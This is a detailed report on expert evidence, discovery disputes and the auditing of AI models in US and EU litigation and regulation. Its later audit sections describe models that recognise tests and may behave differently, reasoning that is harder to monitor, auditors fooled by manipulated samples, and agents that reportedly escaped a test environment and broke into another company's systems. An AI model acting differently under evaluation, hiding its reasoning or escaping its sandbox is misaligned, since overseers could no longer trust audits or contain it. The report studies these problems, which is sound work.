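Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. The parties can still call their own experts, and in civil cases they usually pay for the appointed one. A good precedent is *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software copyright case from the early 1990s about whether one program copied another. The trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT. The federal appeals court in New York, which also hears appeals from Judge Stein's rulings, approved the trial judge's reliance on Davis.

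Courts rarely appoint their own experts. Cecil and Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). Of the 431 who replied, 86 had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done it only once. Nearly all were satisfied with the result, but many thought only an unusual case justified an appointment. They were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence, and had trouble finding a suitable person in time and arranging payment. The survey is old, but these obstacles remain. AI adds another, because many leading researchers have worked for AI companies or already advise one side.

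Judges in the survey also reported that the outcome almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice. This shows that neutral experts are influential, but it doesn't show that they are right. A neutral expert on memorisation would still have to choose a passage length and a threshold, and a jury might treat those choices as facts. A panel makes the court less dependent on one person but takes longer. In 1996, a federal judge appointed four scientists to review claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, and they took about two years to report that the evidence didn't support those claims.

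A judge can also appoint a special master, a court official who is often a lawyer or retired judge, to handle complicated matters before trial under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A master with technical help could supervise a test on a company's secret files without giving them to its opponent. But the judge normally decides objections to the master's factual findings afresh, so the parties may argue the same point twice. Amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise the court, are cheaper. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November 2026. But many amicus briefs support one side, and nobody cross-examines the people who write them.

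England relies more on changing what the parties' own experts do. In civil cases, experts' duty to help the court overrides any obligation to their clients, and they must confirm in their reports that they have complied with that duty. The court can make opposing experts meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't, and why. It can also tell the parties to share one expert, or it can question both sides' experts together.

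The evidence that these measures work is mostly the opinion of judges and lawyers who have used them, and results in individual cases are mixed. In *Bates v. Post Office*, the experts agreed in a joint statement that they had seen strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that caused lasting errors in branch accounts, which greatly narrowed the argument over whether Horizon was at fault. But experts in English criminal cases have a similar duty, and it didn't protect the defendants in the earlier prosecutions. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had breached this duty by not disclosing bugs he knew about.

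US judges can order a joint statement too, although no federal rule requires one. A joint statement would suit the Mosaic dispute better than a neutral expert. Both sides' experts could apply their methods to the same 1,000 outputs and list the ones they disagreed on. Judge Breyer could then read those outputs himself.

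## What must each side disclose so that the other can check the evidence?

Two experts can compare results on the same outputs only if each has access to the other's material. US courts have no single rule about how much each side must disclose. They have let opponents inspect training data and source code under tight security, but they have mostly let lawyers keep the failed attempts in their own testing confidential. An opponent may see ten striking outputs without learning whether they took ten prompts or 10,000. In the EU, a company that withholds evidence can lose on the point that evidence concerns, though the strictest EU rule on withholding covers injuries and damaged property, not copyright or discrimination.

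### Training data

According to Futurism, OpenAI first let outsiders look at its training data in 2024, under an agreement with authors who were suing it in California. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the authors' lawyers and experts had to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office, show identification, sign a non-disclosure agreement and use a computer with no network connection. They could take notes but couldn't copy any training data into them.

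The plaintiffs in New York got a similar arrangement, known as the sandbox. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently, and offered the plaintiffs laptops in a room in San Francisco to search it themselves. The News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. In November OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times shouldn't have been using for storage, and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

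The plaintiffs then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. In the pending sanctions motion, they allege that OpenAI handed over its own searches of the training data nine months after telling the court it couldn't run such searches, and that it had looked for their articles before.

Searching the data directly let the plaintiffs count works instead of inferring training from the model's behaviour. Their experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI replies that nothing shows it copied the other 4.5 million. A count like this depends on what qualifies as a match. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment without a trial only on articles that pass two tests:

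- At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy.
- The two texts share a run of at least 16 words.

A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, so at least 399 of them must appear. A text can still pass the first test if its headline is missing or its ending has changed. The second test makes it unlikely that the texts match only because two reporters described the same event in similar terms, especially as the experts removed quotations before comparing them. The plaintiffs leave articles below these thresholds to a jury.

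An inspection covers only data that still exists and that the company makes available. The news publishers' motion mentions that the authors planned to file their own motion accusing OpenAI of destroying data related to books. If a dataset is gone, finding nothing in the remaining data proves little. But the authors may not need such a search to prove copying. Their *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) says that OpenAI and Microsoft don't dispute copying the authors' works and rely on fair use instead.

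### Source code

The New York court also allowed the plaintiffs to examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The best-known argument for this kind of access comes from a criminal case about DNA software.

In 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting and found a revolver along the route he had taken. The DNA on it was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors used the DNA program TrueAllele, which linked him to the gun. Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code before cross-examining its co-creator, Mark Perlin. The trial judge refused, but an appeals court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) and ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

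Under the ruling, a defendant who wants the code of new DNA software must show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else relevant. If the request succeeds, the defendant also gets the records of testing, design, bugs and later changes.

The court was concerned that nobody independent had checked whether TrueAllele's code correctly carried out its method. It cited earlier reviews that found errors in a breathalyser and two other DNA programs. One was STRmix, whose developers complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed it (STRmix, 2021). Cybergenetics reported that the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (*Hudson County files motion for reconsideration*, 2021).

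Code review is useful even after a good validation study. If a bug corrupts one result in 10,000, a study of 3,000 samples has a 74% chance of missing it, but a programmer reading the code might spot it. Validation is still needed after code review, because bug-free code can implement a bad method.

Source code is less informative about a language model, because most of the model's behaviour comes from its weights. An expert has to run the model to find out what it does. The code can still show how the company filtered its training data, whether it removed duplicates, and how it blocks certain outputs.

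### Scoring formulas

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores improved compared with the Texas average. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a secret program. The program divided each teacher's score by its standard error and put the teacher in the lowest category if the result was below −2. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective.

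If the errors in such scores follow a normal distribution, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will fall below −2 by chance in a given year. The teachers' expert also pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99. A teacher just below −2 had good reason to check the calculation, but the district conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score. The expert couldn't either, despite having much more access than a teacher would. The district didn't check SAS's work, and it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis and might alter everyone else's ratings.

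In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that they were denied a fair procedure because they couldn't check the results of SAS's secret formula. He didn't think SAS had to reveal the formula. If a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm whose results people can't check, he wrote, the remedy is to stop using it that way, "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

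The judge rejected the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So the teachers had a right to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but no right to a score that measured good teaching. The district settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The American Federation of Teachers says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers can't independently test or challenge.

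The ruling applies the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts public bodies. If a private employer or landlord rejects someone because of a secret score, that person has to find another legal claim and then seek the formula as evidence.

### Prompts and failed attempts

Plaintiffs also withhold information, which can make a success rate look higher than it is. Suppose an investigator makes 1,000 attempts to get a chatbot to reproduce news articles, and ten succeed, a rate of 1%. If she discloses all ten successes but only 99 of the 990 failures, the rate appears to be 10/109, or about 9%. If she discloses only ten failures, it appears to be 50%, and if she discloses none, 100%.

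The ten outputs are genuine in every case, and they show that the chatbot can reproduce those articles. The failed attempts matter if she claims that it often does so, or that its safeguards don't work.

US law gives her some grounds for keeping the failures to herself. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers and their agents prepare for a lawsuit, and it almost completely protects anything that would reveal a lawyer's thinking. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the California authors' case, OpenAI asked for the full record of the tests the authors' lawyers ran before suing. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce it, including prompts that hadn't supported their claims. The authors said OpenAI could run its own tests, but he answered that it couldn't replicate theirs without the exact prompts and account settings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's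 *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him in August 2024. She called the prompts "queries crafted by counsel" that showed the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT (quoted in Inside Class Actions, *A Closer Look*, 2026). The plaintiffs had given up protection for the prompts behind the examples in their complaint, but not for their other prompts (McGuireWoods, 2024).

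*Concord v. Anthropic* produced a compromise. In May 2025 Judge van Keulen refused to make the music publishers hand over all their undisclosed prompts, calling the request overbroad, according to Midpage. But the publishers also planned to use their own tests to show that Claude's safeguards had failed. On 12 October she held that this waived their protection to a limited extent. They had to give some overall figures for their investigation, and three numbers for the random sample of 5 million records that Anthropic had produced:

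1. how many of the records came from the publishers or their agents;
2. how many of those produced song lyrics;
3. how many triggered Claude's safeguards or otherwise failed to produce lyrics.

She didn't make them reveal their investigators' usernames, because Anthropic could have used those to find the prompts in its own logs.

This works well statistically because the sample is random. Suppose the full dataset holds 500 million records, so the sample contains 1% of them, and the publishers' side wrote 10,000 of the prompts. About 100 of those prompts should be in the sample. If 30 of them produced lyrics, the success rate for all 10,000 was about 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. Anthropic would learn this without seeing any of the prompts, though it would have to trust the publishers' counting.

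The two sides soon disagreed about how to apply the compromise to another 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. The *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) sets out their positions. Anthropic wanted the same three numbers for these records, to know the "denominator" behind any successes. The publishers replied that the records weren't a random sample, that they would rely only on other users' conversations in the set, and that numbers for such a small set might help Anthropic work out which prompts were theirs.

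The publishers are right that a success rate calculated from this set of conversations would mislead, because a search for lyrics tends to find conversations in which Claude produced them. But if the publishers present the conversations as the work of ordinary users, somebody has to remove their investigators' prompts first. Anthropic can recognise the nearly 5,000 records the publishers have disclosed, but not the undisclosed ones. A neutral person with access to the usernames could remove the prompts without showing either side anything new.

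OpenAI's request in March 2026 for the prompts behind the New York Times's examples raises the same issue. OpenAI has argued since February 2024 that the Times manipulated its prompts to force ChatGPT to copy. A developer can sometimes use its own records to reconstruct an opponent's attempts, and the News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI searched its logs for the Times's examples soon after the newspaper sued. They also accuse OpenAI of destroying nearly all the logs from the developer interface it searched. If that is true, the Times may have the only full record of its failed attempts.

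Expert witnesses have to disclose more than lawyers do. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert's report must include the facts or data the expert considered. But the rule generally protects the work of a consultant who won't testify. A law firm could have a consultant try 1,000 prompts and give the witness only the ten that worked. The witness could then truthfully disclose only those ten.

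Companies can also keep unfavourable tests private. Workday was able to withhold its bias tests from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had directed the testing. In New York, the news publishers asked for any evaluations of copying that OpenAI had done since the lawsuits began, or at least a list of those it was withholding as privileged. Judge Wang denied the request, though the publishers may ask again. A party that offers a rate should have to disclose every attempt that went into it. This rule, which underlies the *Concord* order, would be the fairest to both sides.

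### Who may see confidential material?

Protective orders in these cases usually have at least two levels. Outside lawyers and approved experts can see material in the stricter one, often labelled "attorneys' eyes only", but the lawyers' clients cannot, so a novelist may never see the evidence about her own book. Companies have an incentive to overuse the label. In *Concord*, Judge van Keulen made Anthropic move many documents, including prompts and outputs, to a lower level, while some information about its training data stayed at the stricter one.

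The parties may also dispute which experts can see confidential material. Visual artists suing the makers of several image generators chose as their expert Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose team created Glaze and Nightshade, programs that alter pictures to interfere with models trained on them. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros barred the artists from showing him the defendants' most confidential files, and Judge William Orrick upheld her decision that August in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Orrick accepted that Zhao wasn't a market competitor, but agreed that his research put him in an "adversarial posture" towards the defendants' products and that he might inadvertently use their secrets. Zhao may still testify as long as he doesn't see those files.

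A magistrate judge in New York took a narrower view of who counts as a competitor. OpenAI had tried to withhold documents from an expert linked to a small Chilean company that works on language bias in AI. The judge called OpenAI's idea of a competitor "wildly overbroad" because it would cover anyone working in AI, according to Law360's *Magistrate Judge* (2025).

The *Andersen* ruling is understandable, since someone who builds tools to disrupt a product can't easily forget how it works. But the people best able to find a model's weaknesses have often published attacks on similar models. If courts applied the same reasoning to all of them, plaintiffs would have to choose from experts who have never published such attacks.

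Companies have good reasons to want some of this secrecy. A stolen training dataset or model can't be recalled, and a court order doesn't stop hackers from attacking an expert's computer. Prompts that defeat a safeguard can help other people defeat it too. Inspection on the company's premises reduces these risks, but it gives the company control over its opponent's working conditions. The *Pickett* court answered the argument about competition by saying that trade-secret law exists to stop business rivals from stealing secrets, and that a protective order can do this without hiding evidence from a defendant.

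User privacy is a stronger objection, because the users aren't parties to the case and mostly don't know that lawyers may read their conversations. In a June 2025 filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI said that the order to keep deleted chats threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. It later restricted copying and printing of the 20 million conversations it had to produce. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ordered to Turn Over Millions of ChatGPT Records* (2025) reports that the court concluded OpenAI could hand over the anonymised conversations without compromising anyone's privacy. The court may have been too confident, since a long conversation can identify someone without naming them. But that risk is a better argument for controlled access than for letting the company alone decide what the conversations show.

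The public sees much less than the parties do. The published version of the authors' brief blacks out the number of books that OpenAI allegedly downloaded from pirate sites, and the share of new books that the authors say are AI-generated. Outside statisticians can't check figures like these unless the judge unseals them.

### European rules

European law relies more on duties that apply to the company than on the parties' requests to each other. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on one of these duties in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check indicated that she couldn't afford it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company responsible must explain, in a form she can understand, how it used her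 data to reach the result. The company can't just give her a complicated formula, but it might meet the duty by telling her how different data would have changed the result.

If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the privacy regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is more than the Houston teachers had before they sued, but it wouldn't have solved their problem. Someone who learns that €200 more in monthly income would have changed the decision still can't tell whether the company calculated the score correctly. One person's explanation also doesn't show whether the system rejects women more often than men.

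The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives courts stronger powers in a narrower set of cases. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a patient claims that an AI-controlled insulin pump gave her the wrong dose, and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence as far as necessary and proportionate, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective.

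The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for instance with good test results. The disclosure duty applies to both sides, so the claimant may have to produce her own records.

This puts pressure on companies to keep test records that a court can follow. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, so it doesn't help a novelist whose book a company copied or an applicant whom a hiring tool rejected. The European Commission proposed similar disclosure rules for other claims about harm from high-risk AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

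The AI Act gives the most access, but to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the company's interface or by other technical means. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

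The Commission must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so a publisher can't expect to read what the Commission finds. But the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template includes a list of the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped. A newspaper could learn from this list that a developer had collected text from its site, but not which articles.

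## What would make a model audit admissible and credible?

A model audit is most likely to withstand a challenge if the auditor specifies the claim before testing it, tests the version in dispute and keeps everything the other side needs to repeat the work. Querying a model can be enough to establish many kinds of unequal treatment, though it may not reveal that a company has tampered with the answers. Evidence from inside a model isn't yet reliable enough to prove a case by itself. A law that requires audits doesn't guarantee good ones. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, but the published audits often can't show whether a particular employer's tool discriminates.

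### An invented audit of a hiring model

Suppose an employer uses a model to score CVs from 0 to 100 and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A rejected applicant claims that the model scores women lower than equally qualified men. Her expert draws 2,000 CVs at random from those the employer received and makes two copies of each, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. The copies are otherwise identical, so the two imaginary applicants are equally qualified.

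| | Woman's copy passes | Woman's copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy passes | 520 | 90 |
| Man's copy fails | 50 | 1,340 |

The men's copies pass 30.5% of the time and the women's 28.5%. Only the 140 pairs with different results provide evidence about whether sex matters. If it didn't, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either copy, so the expected split is 70 to 70, with a standard deviation of √140/2, or 5.9. The actual split is 3.4 standard deviations from that, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The gap is 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. An expert who ignored the pairing and treated the copies as two separate groups would find a difference of only 1.4 standard deviations and might report no gap.

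Rule 702(a) requires expert testimony to help the court decide the disputed fact. Before running the test, the expert should write down her claim that a woman's name lowers a CV's chance of scoring at least 70, along with the model's version, the cutoff, the job description and any instructions the employer added. If the employer rejected the applicant using version 3 and the expert tested version 4, the judge could exclude the results. Her claim also has to match the legal theory. This test measures how a name affects the model's scores, while a disparate impact claim concerns the selection rates of real applicants, which could differ between men and women because the model penalises career breaks.

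Rule 702(b) requires the expert to have enough data. She needs to record which jobs and dates the CVs came from, how she drew them and which ones she left out. Preferably, the other side should be able to verify the draw. Her report would be much weaker if she had produced the 2,000 pairs by writing 20 CVs herself and rewording each one 100 times.

The method comes under 702(c), and a poor choice of names could invalidate the audit. If every man is named Gregory and every woman Kayleigh, the model may be reacting to the social class or age those names suggest. The expert should use many names for each sex, matched on those characteristics, and also run placebo audits in which both names are men's. At a threshold of p = 0.05, about 5% of the placebo audits should find a gap. If 20% do, the coin-toss calculation is wrong and the p-value in the real audit is too small. Placebo audits are easy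 to add because they need only more queries. The expert should also report the false negative rate. This audit would miss a true gap of one percentage point about 60% of the time, so finding no gap wouldn't show that the model was fair.

Finally, 702(d) requires the expert to apply the method properly and not to overstate the result. Suppose she also tests 12 job categories separately and finds a p-value of 0.02 for engineering. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 13 tests, including the overall one, the threshold is about 0.0038, so the overall result remains significant but the engineering result doesn't. If she reported only the engineering result, the judge would have good reason to exclude her opinion.

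Replication is the best answer to a claim that the expert made a mistake, though the rule doesn't separately require it. She should give the vendor the CVs, the code and every output, including those from abandoned runs. The vendor can then repeat the audit with different names. If the vendor has deleted version 3 since the lawsuit began, it has little basis for objecting that nobody can reproduce her result.

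### What each level of access can establish

The expert in this example needed only to submit CVs and see the scores. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access and distinguish it from several deeper kinds. For the hiring model, the differences would be roughly these:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
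|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The model scores identical CVs differently by sex | Why it does so, and whether the employer uses the same model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Small differences that a rounded score hides | Most of the model's workings |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with freedom to modify the model | Which internal signals change the score, and which unusual CVs trigger unfair treatment | Where the bias came from |
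| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own tests | Whether the vendor trained on biased past decisions or knew of the problem | How the model treats a new CV |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries are a poor way to find rare failures, because nobody can try every possible input. Queries also don't let an auditor test a model separately from the filters around it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, value black-box access more highly and consider it the minimum for an informative audit. It works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice, provided the company gives the auditor the same system its customers use.

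The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models and measured how accurately an automated auditor could estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing program, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Letting the auditor see inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

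In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. The models were tiny, with five inputs, so these figures won't carry over to a commercial system. Still, the results suggest that a rejected applicant shouldn't need a vendor's weights to prove unequal scoring, but that an auditor who suspects tampering may need more than queries.

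Outside auditors usually get only the access the developer chooses to give them, often just the ability to send queries, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

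Developers can protect their secrets while giving auditors more access than that. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors could run any test on a model without being able to copy its weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that technical evaluators work in "clean rooms" with no outside network connection, while auditors who review only policies would never see the weights. But even full technical access has limits. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams know most about how a system works, yet outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

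### How a company can mislead an auditor

A company can deceive an auditor by choosing which genuine records to hand over. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women applied, and the model passed 1,500 of the men (30%) and 1,000 of the women (20%). When the auditor asks for a sample, the company picks 500 records for each sex, including exactly 150 passes in each group. The sample then shows a 30% pass rate for both sexes.

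*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how companies could manipulate audit data in ways like this, along with statistical tests for detecting the manipulation. A simple check is to compare the sample with the whole applicant pool. If the women in the sample have more experience than the women in the pool, the company probably didn't choose them at random. But a careful company could make the sample match the pool on experience too, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, or use a selection method the company can't control.

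Explanation tools can also be manipulated. Two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a decision by changing the inputs and observing the output. Many of the altered inputs don't resemble real applications, so a company can detect them and send them to a fair substitute model while the biased model still evaluates real applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that both tools can then make a discriminating model appear fair. An expert who relies on such an explanation should confirm it by changing the relevant input in realistic CVs.

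The paired-name audit would be harder for the vendor to game if the expert applied through the employer's ordinary website and spread the applications over several weeks. If the vendor ran the tests, it could recognise them and adjust the scores. It could also train its next model on the test CVs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies often won't promise not to train on evaluation data. A second audit should therefore use new CVs.

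### Models that recognise a test

A language model might recognize an audit as a test and behave differently, without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's researchers found signs that Claude Opus 4.6, during tests before its release, sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). According to Anthropic's figures, cited in Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, such signs appeared on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

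Those rates don't show that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. If it did, an audit would understate the problem. Suppose a hiring model recognised 26% of the expert's CVs as tests and treated men and women identically in those cases. The audit would measure only 74% of the real gap, so a measured gap of 2.0 percentage points would imply a real gap of about 2.7. The best check is to compare the model's behaviour in the audit with its behaviour in records of ordinary use.

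Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card (the developer's published report of test results). OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol (both cited in Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise that it was being tested.

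### Evidence from inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher collects these numbers from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest replies, and trains a small program called a probe to tell the two kinds apart by their activations.

An expert might train a probe that identifies an applicant's sex from the hiring model's activations 95% of the time. This would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to score CVs. To test that, the expert could remove the pattern the probe found and score the CVs again. If the gap between men's and women's scores fell from 2.0 points to 0.2, and removing random patterns of the same size made no difference, the expert would have fairly good evidence that the pattern contributes to the gap.

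Feature-based methods don't need labelled examples at the start. A common one, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is an interpretation, so a feature labelled "women" might respond to nursing jobs instead.

The method that found signs of test awareness in Claude describes a model's activations in sentences. One model writes a description of the activations, a second tries to reconstruct the activations from it, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and helped automated auditors investigate a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. But the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions.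 Dubach notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so an auditor needs to confirm them another way. The 26% figure for test awareness also depends on this method.

Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With 3,000 example conversations, a probe given only the reply had an AUC of 0.90, and one also given a single internal layer reached 0.98. In these examples, the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. The probes may have learned to detect the instruction to lie, which would be absent from most real lies.

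A drop in AUC from 0.99 to 0.67 would matter a great deal in court. If the scores for lies and honest replies both follow bell curves of the same width, a probe with a 5% false positive rate catches about 95% of lies at the higher AUC and about 15% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 19 to 3.

Probes do fairly well on the first *Daubert* factor, testability, because anyone with the model and labelled examples can test them. Their error rates are known only for cases like those in the test, and there is no accepted standard for choosing the layer, examples or threshold. Peer review varies. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website.

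General acceptance is the hardest factor to satisfy for broad claims about what a model "knew" or "intended". Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that tools that translate internal activity into text are already the basis of monitors at Anthropic, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

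A judge could reasonably admit results from a probe if an expert had validated it on the same model and on similar cases, made a narrow claim, and reported the error rates. Text descriptions of activations are better used as leads for further tests. In the hiring case, the paired CVs would remain the main evidence, and the probe would help explain the result.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares sexes and racial groups using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, calculated from either selection rates or the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no passing ratio. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's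 *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgments, and the employer makes that assessment. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, since lawyers might consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

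The published audits have serious weaknesses of their own. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them from 44 reports:

- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator.
- Employers could pool their data with other employers' data, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.
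- 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.
- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing demographic data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 54 of 200 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.90 times the men's, and another 100 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 100 were women, the ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.71, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

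They recommend that auditors also report how often the tool selected applicants of unknown sex or race. In this example, if the tool selected 25 of the 100 applicants, the possible range narrows to between 0.65 and 1.17, assuming the men's rate stays the same.

The law's use of the median creates another problem for tools that give scores. Suppose men's and women's scores both average 50 and follow bell curves, but the standard deviation is 12 for men and 10 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit's ratio is 1. An employer that interviews only people who score above 65 would select 10.6% of the men and 6.7% of the women, a ratio of 0.63. An expert who offered the audit as evidence about that employer would have trouble satisfying Rule 702(a), because the audit tested a cutoff that the employer didn't use.

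Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% never reached the department. DLA Piper reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department now has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

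### Standards and independence

Local Law 144 specifies a calculation, while other rules are mainly about the auditor or the company's procedures. Three examples show how much they differ:

| Rule | What the auditor examines | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | No part in developing, selling or using the tool, and no job or financial interest at the employer or vendor |
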